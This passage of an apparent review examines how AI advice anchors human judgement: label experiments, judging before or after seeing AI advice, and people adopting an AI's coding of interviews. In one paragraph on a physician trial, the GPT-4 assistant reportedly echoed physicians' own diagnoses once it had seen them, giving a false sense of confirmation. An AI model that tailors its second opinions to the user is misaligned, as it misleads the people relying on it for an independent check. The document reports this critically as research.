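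Koehler and Beauregard asked people for their "own" guess, ignoring the advice, and then for a final one. An experimenter could decide between these accounts by repeating this method with a credible adviser for some people and a less credible one for others. If credibility affects only deliberate use of the advice, the two groups' own guesses should be equally close to the adviser's, and only their final guesses should differ. The answer would matter for AI assistants because a user who learns to distrust an assistant might deliberately stop using its interpretation and still be influenced by it.

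### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Research on advice from machines has mostly studied how people use it deliberately, and for some years the findings seemed to contradict each other. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm and not a person. They found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is the wrong choice. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation.

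The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because people's responses vary with the task and with their experience of the algorithm. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) found more aversion in tasks that people see as subjective, such as dating advice, than in tasks such as analysing data. Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed a more exact rule alongside a meta-analysis. They expect appreciation only if people both believe that the algorithm is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for an answer that fits the individual case, and aversion otherwise.

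This rule is hard to apply to the nurses' transcripts because it can predict opposite reactions to the same list of themes, depending on what each person thinks the task requires. Marek might think the AI is more capable because it can read twenty transcripts in a minute. Ruth might feel that only someone who has talked to the nurses can understand them, in which case the rule predicts she will give the AI's themes less weight than a colleague's.

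The early experiments also tested reactions to a different kind of machine. People in 2015 or 2019 were judging what an experimenter called an algorithm or a statistical model, whereas most people now have talked to an AI. That experience may have changed their expectations, so recent experiments are more useful here.

### The same forecast from an AI or an expert

Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, tested the label in an experiment close to a classic anchoring study. In the days before the 2024 Olympic Games, they asked 273 people to forecast matches in men's football, handball or field hockey. Most participants were involved in one of these sports, and they rated their own expertise at a median of 7 out of 10. For each match, participants gave the probability that a particular team would win and said how sure they were.

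Before answering, a participant saw either no forecast or one labelled as coming from an expert or an AI, which was slightly too high or too low. Each person was randomly shown one of these five versions for each match, so the same person saw both labels many times. Neither an expert nor an AI had made any of the forecasts. The researchers estimated a realistic probability for each match from bookmakers' odds on the tournament winners, then shifted it up or down. On average, the high and low forecasts were about 15 percentage points apart.

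Across 70 matches, estimates were 4.75 points higher after high forecasts than after low ones, an anchoring index of about 0.32 (4.75 divided by the 15-point gap between the forecasts). The effect was about 5.4 points for forecasts labelled AI and 4.1 for those labelled expert, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156). The margin of error runs from AI forecasts shifting estimates about 3 points more than expert forecasts to shifting them half a point less. Strong aversion to the AI is therefore unlikely in this task. A considerably stronger pull from the AI remains possible, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 3 points or more.

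Participants were also slightly more confident in their own estimates after an AI forecast, by 0.1 on a six-point scale. The overall difference was statistically significant, but nearly all of it came from field hockey, where it was 0.29. In football it was 0.02, and in handball confidence was very slightly lower after an AI forecast. Wunderlich and colleagues didn't design the experiment to compare sports, but if an AI label generally made people more confident, one would expect the effect in more than one sport.

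After the last match, participants said which forecasts had helped them most. Seventeen per cent chose the AI's, 29 per cent chose the expert's, and 51 per cent said neither had helped. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group's estimates differed between high and low forecasts.

| Forecasts that participants found most helpful | Pull of "AI" forecasts | Pull of "expert" forecasts |
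|---|---|---|
| The AI's | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| The expert's | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Neither | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| All participants | 5.4 | 4.1 |

With the two labels combined, people who said that neither source had helped still moved by 2.7 points, an index of about 0.18. Like Ines, they may have been unaware of the influence. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that they may also have felt in retrospect that they would have given the same answers anyway. People who preferred the AI did move almost twice as far towards its forecasts as towards the expert's, but people who preferred the expert moved just as far towards the AI's forecasts as towards the expert's. Someone who claims to trust experts more than machines may therefore not behave that way.

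Several features of the experiment could have hidden a difference between the labels. Some participants may not have believed the labels, and none had anything to gain or lose from being accurate. The high forecasts were also about the same as the estimates people gave without a forecast, apparently because people forgot that matches can end in a draw, so most of the anchoring effect came from the low forecasts. It also made some sense to follow those forecasts, since the realistic probabilities behind them were more accurate than the participants' unaided estimates.

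The experiment could also have missed a large difference in trust, in either direction, even if it estimated the total pull well. Wunderlich and colleagues treat the size of the anchoring effect as an indirect measure of trust, though they acknowledge that other things may influence it. If part of the pull is automatic and the same for every source, any difference in trust will look smaller than it is. For example, if 3 of the 4.75 points were automatic and people deliberately used the AI's forecasts twice as much as the expert's, the total pull would be about 5.3 points for the AI and 4.2 for the expert, which is close to what the experiment found.

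The experiment compared the AI with an expert, and for early interpretations that choice may matter more than any of this. Without an AI, the researchers studying the nurses would have heard a first interpretation from one of their own group. If people give an AI about as much weight as an expert, they may well give it more than they give a peer. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no forecasts labelled as coming from an ordinary fan. A related football experiment by Gültekin and Siniksaran (2025) also found no clear difference between algorithmic and human advice, with a slight tendency to follow the AI more.

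### Algorithms against crowds

People seem to favour an algorithm's advice over a crowd's. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three experiments with 1,500 people in total. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw some advice and guessed again. The label attributed the advice either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to "the average guess of 5000 other people". In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct under both labels.

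In the first experiment, each participant saw only one of the labels. The weight of advice was 0.11 higher for the algorithm when the photograph was easy and about 0.14 higher when it was hard. In the second, 514 people saw both labels, and the gap shrank to 0.03 for easy photographs, which could be due to chance, and about 0.07 for hard ones. Seeing both may have made people treat them more alike. In all three experiments, people favoured the algorithm more when the photographs were harder, although Bogert and colleagues note that other researchers have found no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect.

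In the third experiment, the advice for half of the photographs was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight, and the drop was slightly bigger for the algorithm (more than 14 percentage points) than for the crowd (11 points). This resembles the harsh reaction to errors that Dietvorst and colleagues described, although the difference was small and only just statistically significant. The reaction also depends on people being able to see that something is wrong. Anyone looking at a photograph of a crowd has some idea of whether it shows 100 people or 200, but someone who hasn't read the transcripts can't tell that a theme is missing.

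The label also affected people's own work. In the first experiment, people who received the algorithm's advice became more confident in the guesses they made *before* seeing it, and spent slightly less time on each photograph. Neither difference appeared on the first photograph, before they had received any advice. Perhaps they put in less effort once they had learned to expect good help. If so, asking people to judge first may protect them less than it seems to, because a hasty first view might give them little basis for questioning the AI's.

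Bogert and colleagues found a clear preference for the algorithm, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues found no clear preference for the AI. People may rank a machine above a crowd and about level with an expert. The studies also presented advice at different points. Bogert and colleagues' participants guessed before they saw it, so the weight of advice mainly measured deliberate changes. Wunderlich and colleagues' participants saw the forecast first, which left more room for an automatic pull. If labels influence only the deliberate use of advice, they should matter more when people guess first, as they did here. Because the tasks also differed, with one study on counting people and the other on forecasting handball, either explanation could be right, or both.

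### When the answer is a word

People might trust an algorithm to count things in a photograph but not to work with language, because counting suits machines. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) used word puzzles in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*. In each puzzle, people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "base", "room" and "bowling", the answer is "ball". The 154 participants each got 18 puzzles. They answered, received advice and could then change their answer. One group believed the advice came from an algorithm trained on similar puzzles, and the other group believed it was the consensus of other people.

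Half of the advice was right, and the other half was based on a tempting wrong answer that fitted two of the three words. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", for example, the wrong answer was "hair" and the right one was "bow". Sometimes people saw a suggested word, sometimes they saw a probability that their own answer was right, and sometimes they could buy a suggestion for ten cents.

People changed their answers 31 per cent of the time after advice from the algorithm and 18 per cent of the time after advice from the crowd. Yet those advised by the algorithm finished with 67 per cent of their answers correct, compared with 80 per cent for those advised by the crowd. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people relied too readily on the algorithm and became complacent. Their own counts suggest a different explanation. We can use the number of changed answers, and how many of those were right,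 to work out how well each group was doing before the advice.

| | Algorithm label | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 59% | 73% |
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 80% |
| Wrong first answers that people changed | 68% | 60% |
| Right first answers that people changed | 6% | 3% |

The algorithm group was 14 percentage points behind before the advice and 13 points behind after it, so following the algorithm can't have caused most of the gap. The algorithm group's weaker start also explains much of the difference in how often people changed their answers, because people change wrong answers far more often than right ones. A smaller effect of the label remains. People were somewhat more likely to change both right and wrong first answers if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and Bogert and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for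 first answers and several other factors.

It isn't clear why the algorithm group started behind. Chance may have put weaker solvers in it, or different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. People may also have tried less hard on their first answer because they expected an algorithm to help, as may have happened with the photographs. In that case, the label would have hurt their performance by reducing their effort, which is a different problem from believing bad advice.

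Bogert and colleagues found that people were more confident in their final answers after advice from the algorithm than after advice from the crowd, even after adjusting for initial confidence. Bad advice from the algorithm left people about as confident as good advice from the crowd did. An AI label could therefore make people too sure of an answer without making them much more likely to adopt it.

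These puzzles show that the source of advice can matter when the answer isn't a number, but solving them is still quite different from interpretation. Each puzzle has a single correct answer, and a person who hears "bow" can check it against the three words in a few seconds. A theme such as "rigid shifts" takes hours to check against twenty transcripts, and it may be one of several good answers. Bogert and colleagues describe the puzzles as fairly analytical and call for research on tasks that require people to come up with many possibilities.

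### The difference between a label and an AI

Label experiments hold the content constant so only the supposed source can explain the result. Outside the laboratory, the content and the source change together. An AI works fast, so its list is more likely to be the first one anybody sees. It can write in complete, confident sentences about material it has misread. If Ines objects that the list is generic, it can answer with quotations from six transcripts in support of "workload". Wunderlich and colleagues' participants could not argue with a forecast or ask for the reasons behind it.

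The reasons an assistant gives may matter a good deal. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel argued that people discount others' opinions because they can't see the reasons behind them. If so, people should discount an assistant less when it explains itself at length. The explanation may also strengthen the anchor in a second way. According to the selective accessibility model, people who consider an anchor call to mind facts that fit it, and an AI's account of why the nurses left gives the reader some of those facts.

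*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These differences are far larger than any in the label experiments, where an AI at best roughly matched an expert. A label contains no argument, so the weak effects of labels are no reason to expect weak effects from an AI that argues for its view.

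But persuasion differs from anchoring. A persuader chooses arguments to change someone's mind, whereas an unrequested summary of transcripts may contain no argument at all. A good argument can also move people who have already formed a view, so success at persuasion doesn't show that an early interpretation has more influence than a late one. Fundraising and debate are also different from working out what a set of interviews means.

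An experiment could separate the effect of a list's label from the effect of its content by varying both. Four groups of researchers would each receive a list of themes before reading the same transcripts. Two groups would get a list written by an AI, and two would get a list written by an experienced researcher. Within each pair, one group would believe its list came from an AI and the other that it came from a researcher. A fifth group would get no list. Comparing groups that read the same list would show the effect of the label, and comparing groups that saw the same label would show the effect of the content. This design wouldn't test the effect of conversation, because the AI couldn't reply when somebody disagreed with it.

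The existing label experiments are more informative about the practical question of whether people will discount an interpretation if they know an AI produced it. Many products already label AI output. In the experiments with forecasts, photographs and word puzzles, people who believed their advice came from a machine moved at least as far towards it as people who believed it came from humans. A general aversion to machines would have made them move less. Telling the three researchers that an AI wrote their five themes is honest, but it probably won't make them much less likely to follow the list.

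## Does it matter whether the AI or the user judges first?

Changing when people see an AI's answer seems to affect them more than labelling the answer does, at least when the AI is wrong. In experiments where the right answer is agreed, people who record their own judgement before seeing bad AI advice usually copy it less. When the advice is good, the order has mostly made little difference, though in one trial physicians who saw the AI's opinion first made better decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

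### Radiologists and defendants

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside each X-ray (AI-first), and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's (judge-first). When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first radiologists reported it 71 per cent of the time and the judge-first radiologists 65 per cent. With so few participants, that gap is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test).

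The software's red triangles provide better evidence. One appeared beside each finding in which the AI was at least 60 per cent confident. AI-first radiologists reported 20 per cent of the findings just below that threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it, while judge-first radiologists reported 25 and 40 per cent. Findings just above and just below the threshold can't look very different on an X-ray, so the bigger jump in the AI-first group suggests that the triangle itself swayed those radiologists.

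The judge-first radiologists revised only about 5 per cent of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. The two groups were about equally accurate (91 and 90 per cent). The AI was more accurate than either group, so following it more closely should have helped the AI-first radiologists, but they also followed more of its mistakes. Judging first took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

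In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people read witness testimony and then judge whether a defendant was guilty, either before or after seeing an assessment they believed came from an AI. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly among people who saw them before judging. These people had already read the testimony when they saw the assessment and could have formed a view, so reading the evidence first may offer less protection than committing to an answer.

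Earlier results on order varied. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who judged first were less likely to follow an AI's mistakes about food. But Fogliato and colleagues had found no effect of order in a previous experiment. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people matching faces did much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong, but calls the evidence for judging first preliminary.

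### Trainee teachers and a silent pupil

The most informative recent experiment on early interpretations asked people to explain a situation as well as decide what to do about it. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) recruited 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read descriptions of classroom situations and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four interpretations of the evidence behind it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of a panel of seven experts.

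One item described a pupil who rarely volunteered answers in class but took notes, completed tasks and participated in other ways. The experts thought silence alone was too little evidence of disengagement. In its misleading advice, the AI treated the silence as disengagement and recommended calling on pupils at random. A trainee who sees that advice first has a ready explanation for the silence and may pay less attention to the notes and completed tasks. A trainee who has already decided that the pupil is engaged has a reason to question the advice.

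Yan assigned 80 trainees to each of three groups. The judge-first group chose a plan and a reading, saw the AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. The AI-first group saw the recommendation with the classroom description, answered, and then could reread the description and revise. The third group had no AI. In both AI groups, six of the twelve recommendations were sound and six were misleading, and nobody told the trainees which were which. After Yan excluded people who failed an attention check or rushed, 218 remained.

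| | Judge-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading advice** | | |
| Right plan and right reading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both of the AI's choices | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Wrong in some other way | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| **Sound advice** | | |
| Right plan and right reading | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Yan reports these differences as odds ratios. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With misleading advice, the odds were 53.5 ÷ 46.5 = 1.15 for the judge-first group and 37.3 ÷ 62.7 = 0.59 for the AI-first group, so the judge-first group's odds were nearly twice as high. Adjusted for trainees' earlier scores, the ratio was 1.91 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). The judge-first group's odds of copying the AI's whole answer were 0.40 times those of the AI-first group (0.30 to 0.55).

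Judging first improved trainees' readings of the evidence as much as their choice of plan. When the advice was misleading, 58.5 per cent of the judge-first group's readings were right, compared with 40.6 per cent of the AI-first group's. In those cases, the judge-first group did about as well as trainees who had no AI, while the AI-first group did worse.

With sound advice, the odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval of 0.60 to 1.13. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, but judging first could still lower accuracy. If the AI-first group's accuracy was 66 per cent, the judge-first group's could be anywhere from about 54 to 69 per cent. Whether judging first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI's advice is misleading. When it was misleading, judging first raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. If judging first lowers accuracy on sound advice by only the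 1 point observed, it improves accuracy overall once more than about one recommendation in 17 is misleading. If it lowers accuracy by 12 points, more than four in ten would have to be misleading.

Yan's figures imply that, after misleading advice, the AI-first group was almost as confident as the judge-first group (an average of about 69 out of 100, compared with 71), although it was right much less often. Koehler and Beauregard's students, by contrast, had more confidence in an adviser if they saw the advice first. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Yan's trainees rated their confidence in their own answers, not in the AI's.

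### What the order changed

Yan's experiment changed more than the order. The judge-first trainees had to work out an answer without help, commit to it, and then consider the AI's advice as a separate step. The AI-first trainees also had a second step, but were only asked to reread the description. Any of these differences could have produced the benefit. Adding a group that studied each description for as long, but recorded nothing before seeing the advice, would help separate their effects.

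The judge-first group's revisions suggest that resisting the AI was only part of the benefit. These trainees first answered before seeing any advice, so their initial accuracy should have been about the same whether the advice that followed was sound or misleading. After misleading advice, 10.3 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 53.5 per cent ended up right. If those were the only changes, 63.8 per cent had been right at first. After sound advice, 19.5 per cent went from wrong to right and 65.2 per cent ended up right, so on the same assumption 45.7 per cent had been right at first. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so many trainees must also have changed their answers against the advice. Perhaps seeing an AI disagree with them led some trainees to reconsider and find the right answer themselves.

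The advice also differed from a conversation with a current assistant. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations and Yan edited them into fixed texts, so trainees couldn't ask the AI why it thought the silent pupil was disengaged. Half of the texts were misleading, each with one central error, and that is probably far more bad advice than most users would tolerate. The same experts approved the answers and the advice, and every trainee came from one university. The trainees also chose from ready-made interpretations.

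### When the AI is usually right

Judging first helps less when the AI is a better judge than the user. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians worked through written cases, listing possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then choosing a final diagnosis and next steps. They scored 85 per cent on average when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they judged first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75 per cent, and the AI alone scored close to 90 per cent.

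Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first (p = 0.026). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. But the difference makes sense if the AI's opinion was usually better than the physician's, because staying close to that opinion would usually help.

The physicians who judged first were far more willing to change their answers than Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI gave reasons and commented on the physicians' answers, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores. Adding a diagnosis to a list may also feel less like admitting a mistake than reversing a yes-or-no answer.

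Another problem with the trial is that judge-first physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, which seems to have biased its second opinions. Reif and colleagues warned about the same bias in human advisers. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but in a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the AI hadn't seen a physician's answers, its list included all three of that physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3 per cent of the time. The AI's agreement could therefore give physicians an illusion of confirmation. The trial doesn't show how well judging first would work with an AI that couldn't see the user's answer.

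### Halfway to the AI's estimate

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far experts move towards an AI's estimate, but their experiment can't show which order is better. All 28 pathology experts first estimated, without the AI, what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they did the same with the same images, this time with the AI's estimate on the screen from the start. They had therefore judged each image before seeing the AI's estimate, but had probably forgotten many of their answers by then.

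The experts moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, with a mean weight of 0.51. This isn't the usual weight of advice, because it ignores direction:

weight = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + remaining distance from the AI's estimate)

For example, if the AI says 60 per cent, an expert might say 40 per cent in the first session and 20 per cent in the second. She has moved 20 points and is now 40 points from the AI's estimate, so her weight is 20 ÷ (20 + 40) = 0.33, even though she moved away from that estimate. The usual formula would give −1. Any inconsistency between the sessions can therefore look like influence from the AI.

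A second analysis, which does account for direction, gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's estimate and 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate. But no group repeated the task without the AI. Experts might have improved some estimates on a second look anyway, and more accurate estimates tend to be closer to a good AI's. The AI's true influence could therefore be smaller than the figure from either analysis.

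The AI influenced experts even when its estimate was less accurate than their first one. Its weight was 0.30 in those cases and 0.74 when its estimate was more accurate, so the experts seem to have been fairly good at recognising bad advice. Overall, the AI made their estimates more accurate. But in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or about 7 per cent, an expert moved from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one, with the AI's estimate also on the right side.

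Half of the judgements in each session had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure raised the mean weight from 0.48 to 0.54. Experts followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each), but in those cases their estimates were further from the truth with it (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4).

### First impressions of the system

People can also anchor on an early impression of the AI itself. Suppose an assistant counts how many nurses mention pay, and Marek checks the count and finds it correct. The next day it gives him a list of themes, and he trusts the list because the count was right. This differs from Ines's case, where her reading shifted towards the AI's list, because the count didn't suggest any particular theme to Marek. His impression of the AI affects how much he relies on what it says next, and could do so even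 if he writes down his own themes before seeing the AI's.

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which students used an AI to search 30 cooking videos and decide whether the staff were following kitchen rules. The AI recognised some foods and actions reliably and others badly. Some students began with rules that showed its strengths, and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who saw the strengths first made more mistakes over the whole task, apparently because they relied too much on the AI. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated the AI's accuracy on the things it recognised well. Explaining the AI's answers didn't remove the effect of seeing its strengths first.

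A much larger experiment found no such effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables from company reports and asked them to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the remaining seven.

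The two tasks differed in how easily people could check the AI. Beck and colleagues' participants had the relevant table in front of them each time, so they could judge each figure without relying on the AI's past accuracy. Nourani and colleagues' students would have had to watch the videos, which gave them more reason to rely on their impression of the tool. Some of Beck and colleagues' participants may also have missed the early errors and so never formed a bad impression. If ease of checking is the explanation, first impressions should matter a lot with long documents, which are also slow to check.

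People's existing attitude to AI was linked to their accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Among the roughly half of participants who had answered a survey about AI, those with a less favourable view of it caught more of its errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. This is only a correlation, and sceptics would have less of an advantage with an AI that made fewer errors.

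### Order, effort and time pressure

All three main explanations of anchoring predict that an AI will influence people less if they judge first. The results with misleading advice support that prediction, but they can't show which explanation is right because all three predict the same thing. If selective accessibility is right, in its looser form as biased search, people who judge first may also then favour evidence for their own answer. That fits the radiologists' reluctance to revise but not the physicians' readiness to do so, so commitment to a first answer seems to depend on the task and on what the AI offers.

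These experiments also tested a milder case than the one the three researchers faced. The radiologists and trainee teachers saw the AI's answer together with the evidence, whereas the researchers saw the list of themes before reading any transcripts. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a closer comparison, though the anchor wasn't AI advice. Before making an estimate, some people saw an anchor and then background information, while others saw them in the reverse order. The anchor had noticeably more influence when it came first. Those estimates ended up 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68 per cent when the anchor came second. The reported effect size is 0.52 standard deviations, but the averages and spreads imply about 0.8.

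The evidence on effort is mixed, partly because experiments have varied different things. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance to win a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that when money was at stake, people overrode the AI more often and gave more correct answers. They could also decline to answer, and in one comparison without money at stake, they did so 35 per cent of the time without AI advice but only 1 per cent with it. Putting money at stake raised the rate with advice to 7 per cent.

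The resource-rational model predicts that people will rely less on an AI when mistakes have worse consequences for them, so the result with money at stake supports it. Beck and colleagues' bonus may have failed because it went only to the most accurate tenth of participants. It may also have failed because people often didn't know how to spot the AI's errors. They caught 82 per cent of mistyped or invented figures but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, and offering a bonus doesn't improve that understanding. This fits Simmons and colleagues' account of why payment seldom reduces anchoring.

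Beck and colleagues also required some participants to correct any AI figure they rejected, and these participants rejected fewer figures. This seems to fit the resource-rational model, since disagreeing with the AI took more effort. But the extra work came only after participants had decided a figure was wrong, so some may have noticed errors and let them pass. In that case, the AI changed what they reported but not what they believed.

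Insufficient adjustment and the resource-rational model both predict that the AI will have more influence under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues found a small increase, as Rastogi and colleagues had in an earlier experiment with AI advice, but Röseler and colleagues found no increase with ordinary numerical anchors. The difference may be that an AI's estimate is informative, so a pathologist who is short of time has good reason to rely on it, whereas a hint known to be too high or too low is a less useful substitute for thinking. The countdown may also have made the pathologists' unaided estimates less consistent. Those estimates would then predict their later answers less well, and the AI would appear more influential even if the pathologists paid it no more attention.

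## Do people adopt an AI's reading of open-ended material?

People largely adopt an AI's reading, at least when they can see it while they work. In the two studies that measured this most directly, people who saw an AI's labels for interviews or conversations agreed with the AI far more than people who labelled the same material alone. Unlike most of the experiments on who judges first, these studies had no answer key. A set of interviews can support several good readings, so moving towards the AI's isn't necessarily a mistake.

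Suppose forty teams analyse the nurses' transcripts, and half of them see the AI's five themes first. If those teams' accounts end up closer to the AI's than the other teams' accounts do, the list has shifted their reading. The teams with the list might also produce accounts more like one another, narrowing the range of readings. And some might defer to the AI, accepting its themes without checking them against the transcripts, as Ruth did. Of these three effects, only the shift resembles anchoring. Researchers studying AI and open-ended work often measure only one of the effects and draw conclusions about the others. Even a clear shift leaves some doubt about its cause, because Ines, Marek and Ruth would all show one.

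### Policy experts and a list of topics

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to analyse hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. Two read their transcripts and listed the topics they found. The other two also had GPT-4's list of 22 topics from the interviews and its topic labels for each paragraph. The experts in each pair worked separately, then agreed on a joint list.

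| | Without the AI's list | With the AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Topics each expert listed | 14 and 21 | 14 and 12 |
| Different topics across the pair | 27 | 20 |
| Topics in the pair's joint list | 27 | 12 |

(The middle row follows from the overlap within each pair, which was 8 topics without the AI and 6 with it.)

The pair of experts without the AI kept all 27 topics that either of them had found, while the pair with the AI reduced their 20 topics to 12. More than half of the 15-topic difference between the joint lists therefore arose when the experts compared notes. Choi and colleagues report that the experts with the AI's list mostly grouped or removed its topics and seldom added new ones.

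This part of the study is suggestive at best. Each expert worked on an assigned document, so the assisted and unassisted experts may have read different interviews. The two unassisted experts also differed from each other by seven topics, a large gap for a group of two. A longer list isn't necessarily deeper, since one person may list "regulation" as a single topic and another may split it into three. When all four experts discussed both lists, they settled on 20 topics.

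GPT-4's list lost detail, most clearly by omitting five of those 20 topics entirely: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of these took up little of the transcripts. Policing and surveillance accounted for only 6 per cent, but the experts firmly defended its inclusion. GPT-4's topics were also more general and often overlapped. A team that started from such a list would need to notice what was missing, just as the nursing researchers would have to notice the nurses' distrust of managers.

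In the second stage, the experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to the paragraphs of four new transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels displayed, and each transcript went to one expert in each condition. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average kappa between expert and GPT-4 was 0.44 when the expert worked alone and 0.72 when the expert could see GPT-4's labels. Experts applied 44 per cent of GPT-4's labels when working alone and 71 per cent when they could see them.

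This shift towards the AI's reading appeared in all four transcripts, but its size varied greatly, from 0.37 against 0.84 in one to 0.60 against 0.69 in another. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but their test treats every paragraph as independent evidence, although the same four people labelled all of them. Counting each transcript as one comparison gives a p-value of about 0.07.

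The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the AI's labels, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 (excluding one expert slowed by interruptions). Many adults read at about 225 words a minute, so the experts can't have spent long weighing 20 possible topics for each paragraph. They may therefore have accepted the AI's labels without much checking, but the study didn't measure this. Two research assistants took notes while the experts thought aloud, and recorded that those with the AI's list doubted its broad labels at first but became more comfortable with them over time.

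### Labels for 200 conversations

A much larger experiment found a similar shift. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 410 people online. The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Community workers had already written a set of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, with or without GPT-4's suggestions. Some saw the suggestions as plain text, some saw the same text with a note that it came from an AI, and some saw the suggested labels already highlighted.

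When people worked alone, a majority of the five applied 40 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When people saw its suggestions, a majority applied 81 to 87 per cent, depending on how the suggestions were presented. The figure stayed within that range when people knew the suggestions came from an AI, which fits the weak effects of source labels in experiments with forecasts and photographs.

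Majority voting can make a shift look bigger than it was for each person. Suppose each of five people independently has a 45 per cent chance of applying a certain label. A majority will apply it about 41 per cent of the time. If the AI's suggestion raises each person's chance to 68 per cent, a majority will apply it about 81 per cent of the time. A shift of 23 percentage points for each person therefore appears as a shift of 40 points in the majority result. Real people vary more than this example allows, so the true individual shift could be larger or smaller than 23 points.

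The shift was big enough to change what an analyst would conclude. When people worked alone, a majority applied the label "basing decisions on data" to only 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, a majority applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common. If something similar happened with the nurses, a hospital might raise pay because of a theme that few people would have found in the transcripts on their own.

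Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from a different model, Llama, and people moved towards Llama's labels too. Together, the two experiments have nearly the same design as a study that shows people either a high or a low anchor. Comparing each group's labels with those of the model it *hadn't* seen would show how much of the movement depended on the particular suggestions. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people working alone, so switching assistants might not give people a very different reading.

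The suggestions also narrowed the range of readings. Only 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels were applied by all five people when they worked alone, compared with 38 per cent when the labels were already highlighted. Researchers normally take agreement between coders as a sign that labels are reliable. But if every coder has seen the same suggestions, some of their agreement comes from the AI's influence, and a team could mistake it for independent confirmation even if its members never talked to each other.

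There is less evidence that people stopped checking. They took no less time with suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's, compared with 54 without), although an added question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain some of the extra time. They failed simple tests of understanding roughly 12 per cent of the time in every condition. With suggestions, they felt more confident and believed they understood the community better. So they seem to have read the excerpts and still accepted the AI's labels, which looks more like Ines or Marek than Ruth.

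The participants were paid online workers who had no connection to the conversations and chose from labels somebody else had written. Specialists might resist more, though Choi and colleagues' results with policy experts don't offer much support for that. Both studies used versions of GPT-4 that are now well out of date. A current model would probably miss fewer topics, so following it would be sensible more often, but that's no reason to expect people to follow it less.

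### Researchers who edit the AI's themes

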